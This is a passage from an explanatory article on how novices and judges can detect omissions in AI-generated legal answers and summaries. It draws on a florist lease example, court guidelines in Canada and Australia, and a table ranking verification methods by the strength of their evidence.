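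Nielsen and colleagues also recommend comparing many answers side by side. Their example is Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge who asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. When they repeated his questions roughly a year later, the model that had replaced one of Newsom's gave a different answer. The open-source program ChainForge can put the same question to several models many times and save the results, which would have made the unstable answers easier to notice.

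Comparing answers can reveal an omission if at least one includes a point that others leave out. The florist would need only one of ten answers to mention rent. But if all ten leave it out, their agreement may look like proof that nothing is missing. Nielsen and colleagues warn that consistency isn't evidence of correctness, and they cite research in which consistent but wrong answers led people to doubt their own correct beliefs.

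### What courts tell judges about summaries

In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published guidelines that divide judges' uses of AI into three groups. It permits chronologies based on undisputed facts, and summaries if someone verifies them afterwards, according to Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026). The Council treats finding inconsistencies in evidence as high-risk and requires independent verification. It forbids using AI to decide questions of law or fact, or whether a witness is credible.

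How useful the rule on summaries is depends on how judges verify them. To find omissions, a judge has to start from the file and check whether the summary contains what matters. The Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia comes closer to requiring this. Its guidelines let judges use approved tools for summaries but stress that doing so is no substitute for reading or listening to the evidence and submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*.

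Quebec's courts allow only strictly descriptive AI summaries, with independent verification, as Vernier (2026) reports in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*. Judges must also not use AI to interpret the relevance of facts, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. These rules are hard to reconcile, because any summary shorter than its source reflects a choice about which facts are relevant, even if it is strictly descriptive, as the florist's was.

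Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the substance of the Quebec rules but thinks they limit AI too much. He told Canadian Lawyer that confining AI to reproducing what was said wastes its ability to find inconsistencies. He would rather require judges to complete training before they use the tools. The argument is still partly theoretical, since none of the four courts or groups of courts that issued the rules had an approved AI tool at the time.

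Lawyers also may not get to scrutinize an AI summary that a judge reads, as they would each other's documents. Individual Canadian judges generally don't have to disclose that they used AI, as Mach (2026) explains in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. The Council compares AI to other support, such as law clerks and translation software, and expects courts to be open about the systems they use. But a party who doesn't know that a judge read a summary can't point out what it left out.

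These rules assume a trained reader with access to the whole file. A novice can still adopt the most useful part, which is to treat the summary as a guide to what to read, not as a replacement for reading.

### When the alternative is no advice

A novice's most reliable way to find a missing point is usually to ask someone who knows the field. At £300, an hour with a solicitor would pay for itself if it cut the florist's chance of losing £120,000 by as little as 0.25 percentage points. The florist can save time by bringing the lease and the AI's answer and asking what the answer leaves out. Lawyers omit things too, but many would look for rent arrears straight away.

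Spending the same £300 makes no sense in a dispute over a £200 deposit, and many people can't afford it however much is at stake. An opinion piece in National Magazine describes people without lawyers who rely on AI: "They trust the tool because they have nothing else". If the tool is wrong, they may lose a home or custody of their children, and they have no insurer to turn to and no lawyer with a professional duty to check the AI's output.

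People representing themselves were involved in 83% of the Canadian decisions on AI misuse that the legal technology company Lexum examined, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Most of the misuse was invented citations, so the figure doesn't show how often these people missed a key point. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, has noticed that their documents are now better written but contain more fictitious references. Better writing may make it harder for them to tell that something is missing.

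Whether an incomplete answer is better than none depends on what the person would have done without it. A worker who would have abandoned a valid wage claim may gain a great deal from an answer that covers most of the points. Without an answer, the florist might have stayed in the shop, which would have been better than moving out and still owing the same rent. An incomplete answer is most dangerous when it persuades somebody to take a step they can't reverse.

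People without a lawyer can therefore use AI more freely to learn what kind of problem they have, find the relevant law and prepare questions. They need to be more careful before sending a notice, signing a settlement or letting a deadline pass. Some checks are free. The British Columbia court recommended CanLII, a database that helps users find genuine Canadian cases. The florist could ask the landlord to confirm in writing how much rent is owed. An accurate reply would reveal the £300, and an inaccurate one might bring the florist within the exception.

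### Ranking the methods

The methods below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they can uncover missing material. Lists written by experts come first because they have helped models find legal issues and case details that the models otherwise missed. Arguments for and against an answer have been tested more directly with non-experts, but those tests concerned wrong answers rather than missing points.

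| Method | Evidence | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent list | Good results with models and some experts, but untested on novices | What kind of problem it is and where to find a reliable list |
| 2. Facts linked to the source | Model-run versions find some omissions, but the deposition tool has no user test | Which of the missing facts matter |
| 3. Case for and against | Two experiments with people found some help with wrong answers but no clear overall gain | Enough to follow and weigh the arguments |
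| 4. Random sample | Sound arithmetic, but no test with novices | How to recognise an important passage |
| 5. AI-written research guidance | One experiment found no overall benefit | Very little |

The order is different when the methods are ranked by how little expertise they need: following the AI's guidance is easiest, then asking for both sides, finding a list, judging a set of missing facts, and sampling. The easiest method has the worst evidence that it works, so a novice with little time would do better to ask for the other side's case and look for one independent list. The florist could have used the lease as that list and would have needed to read only one clause.
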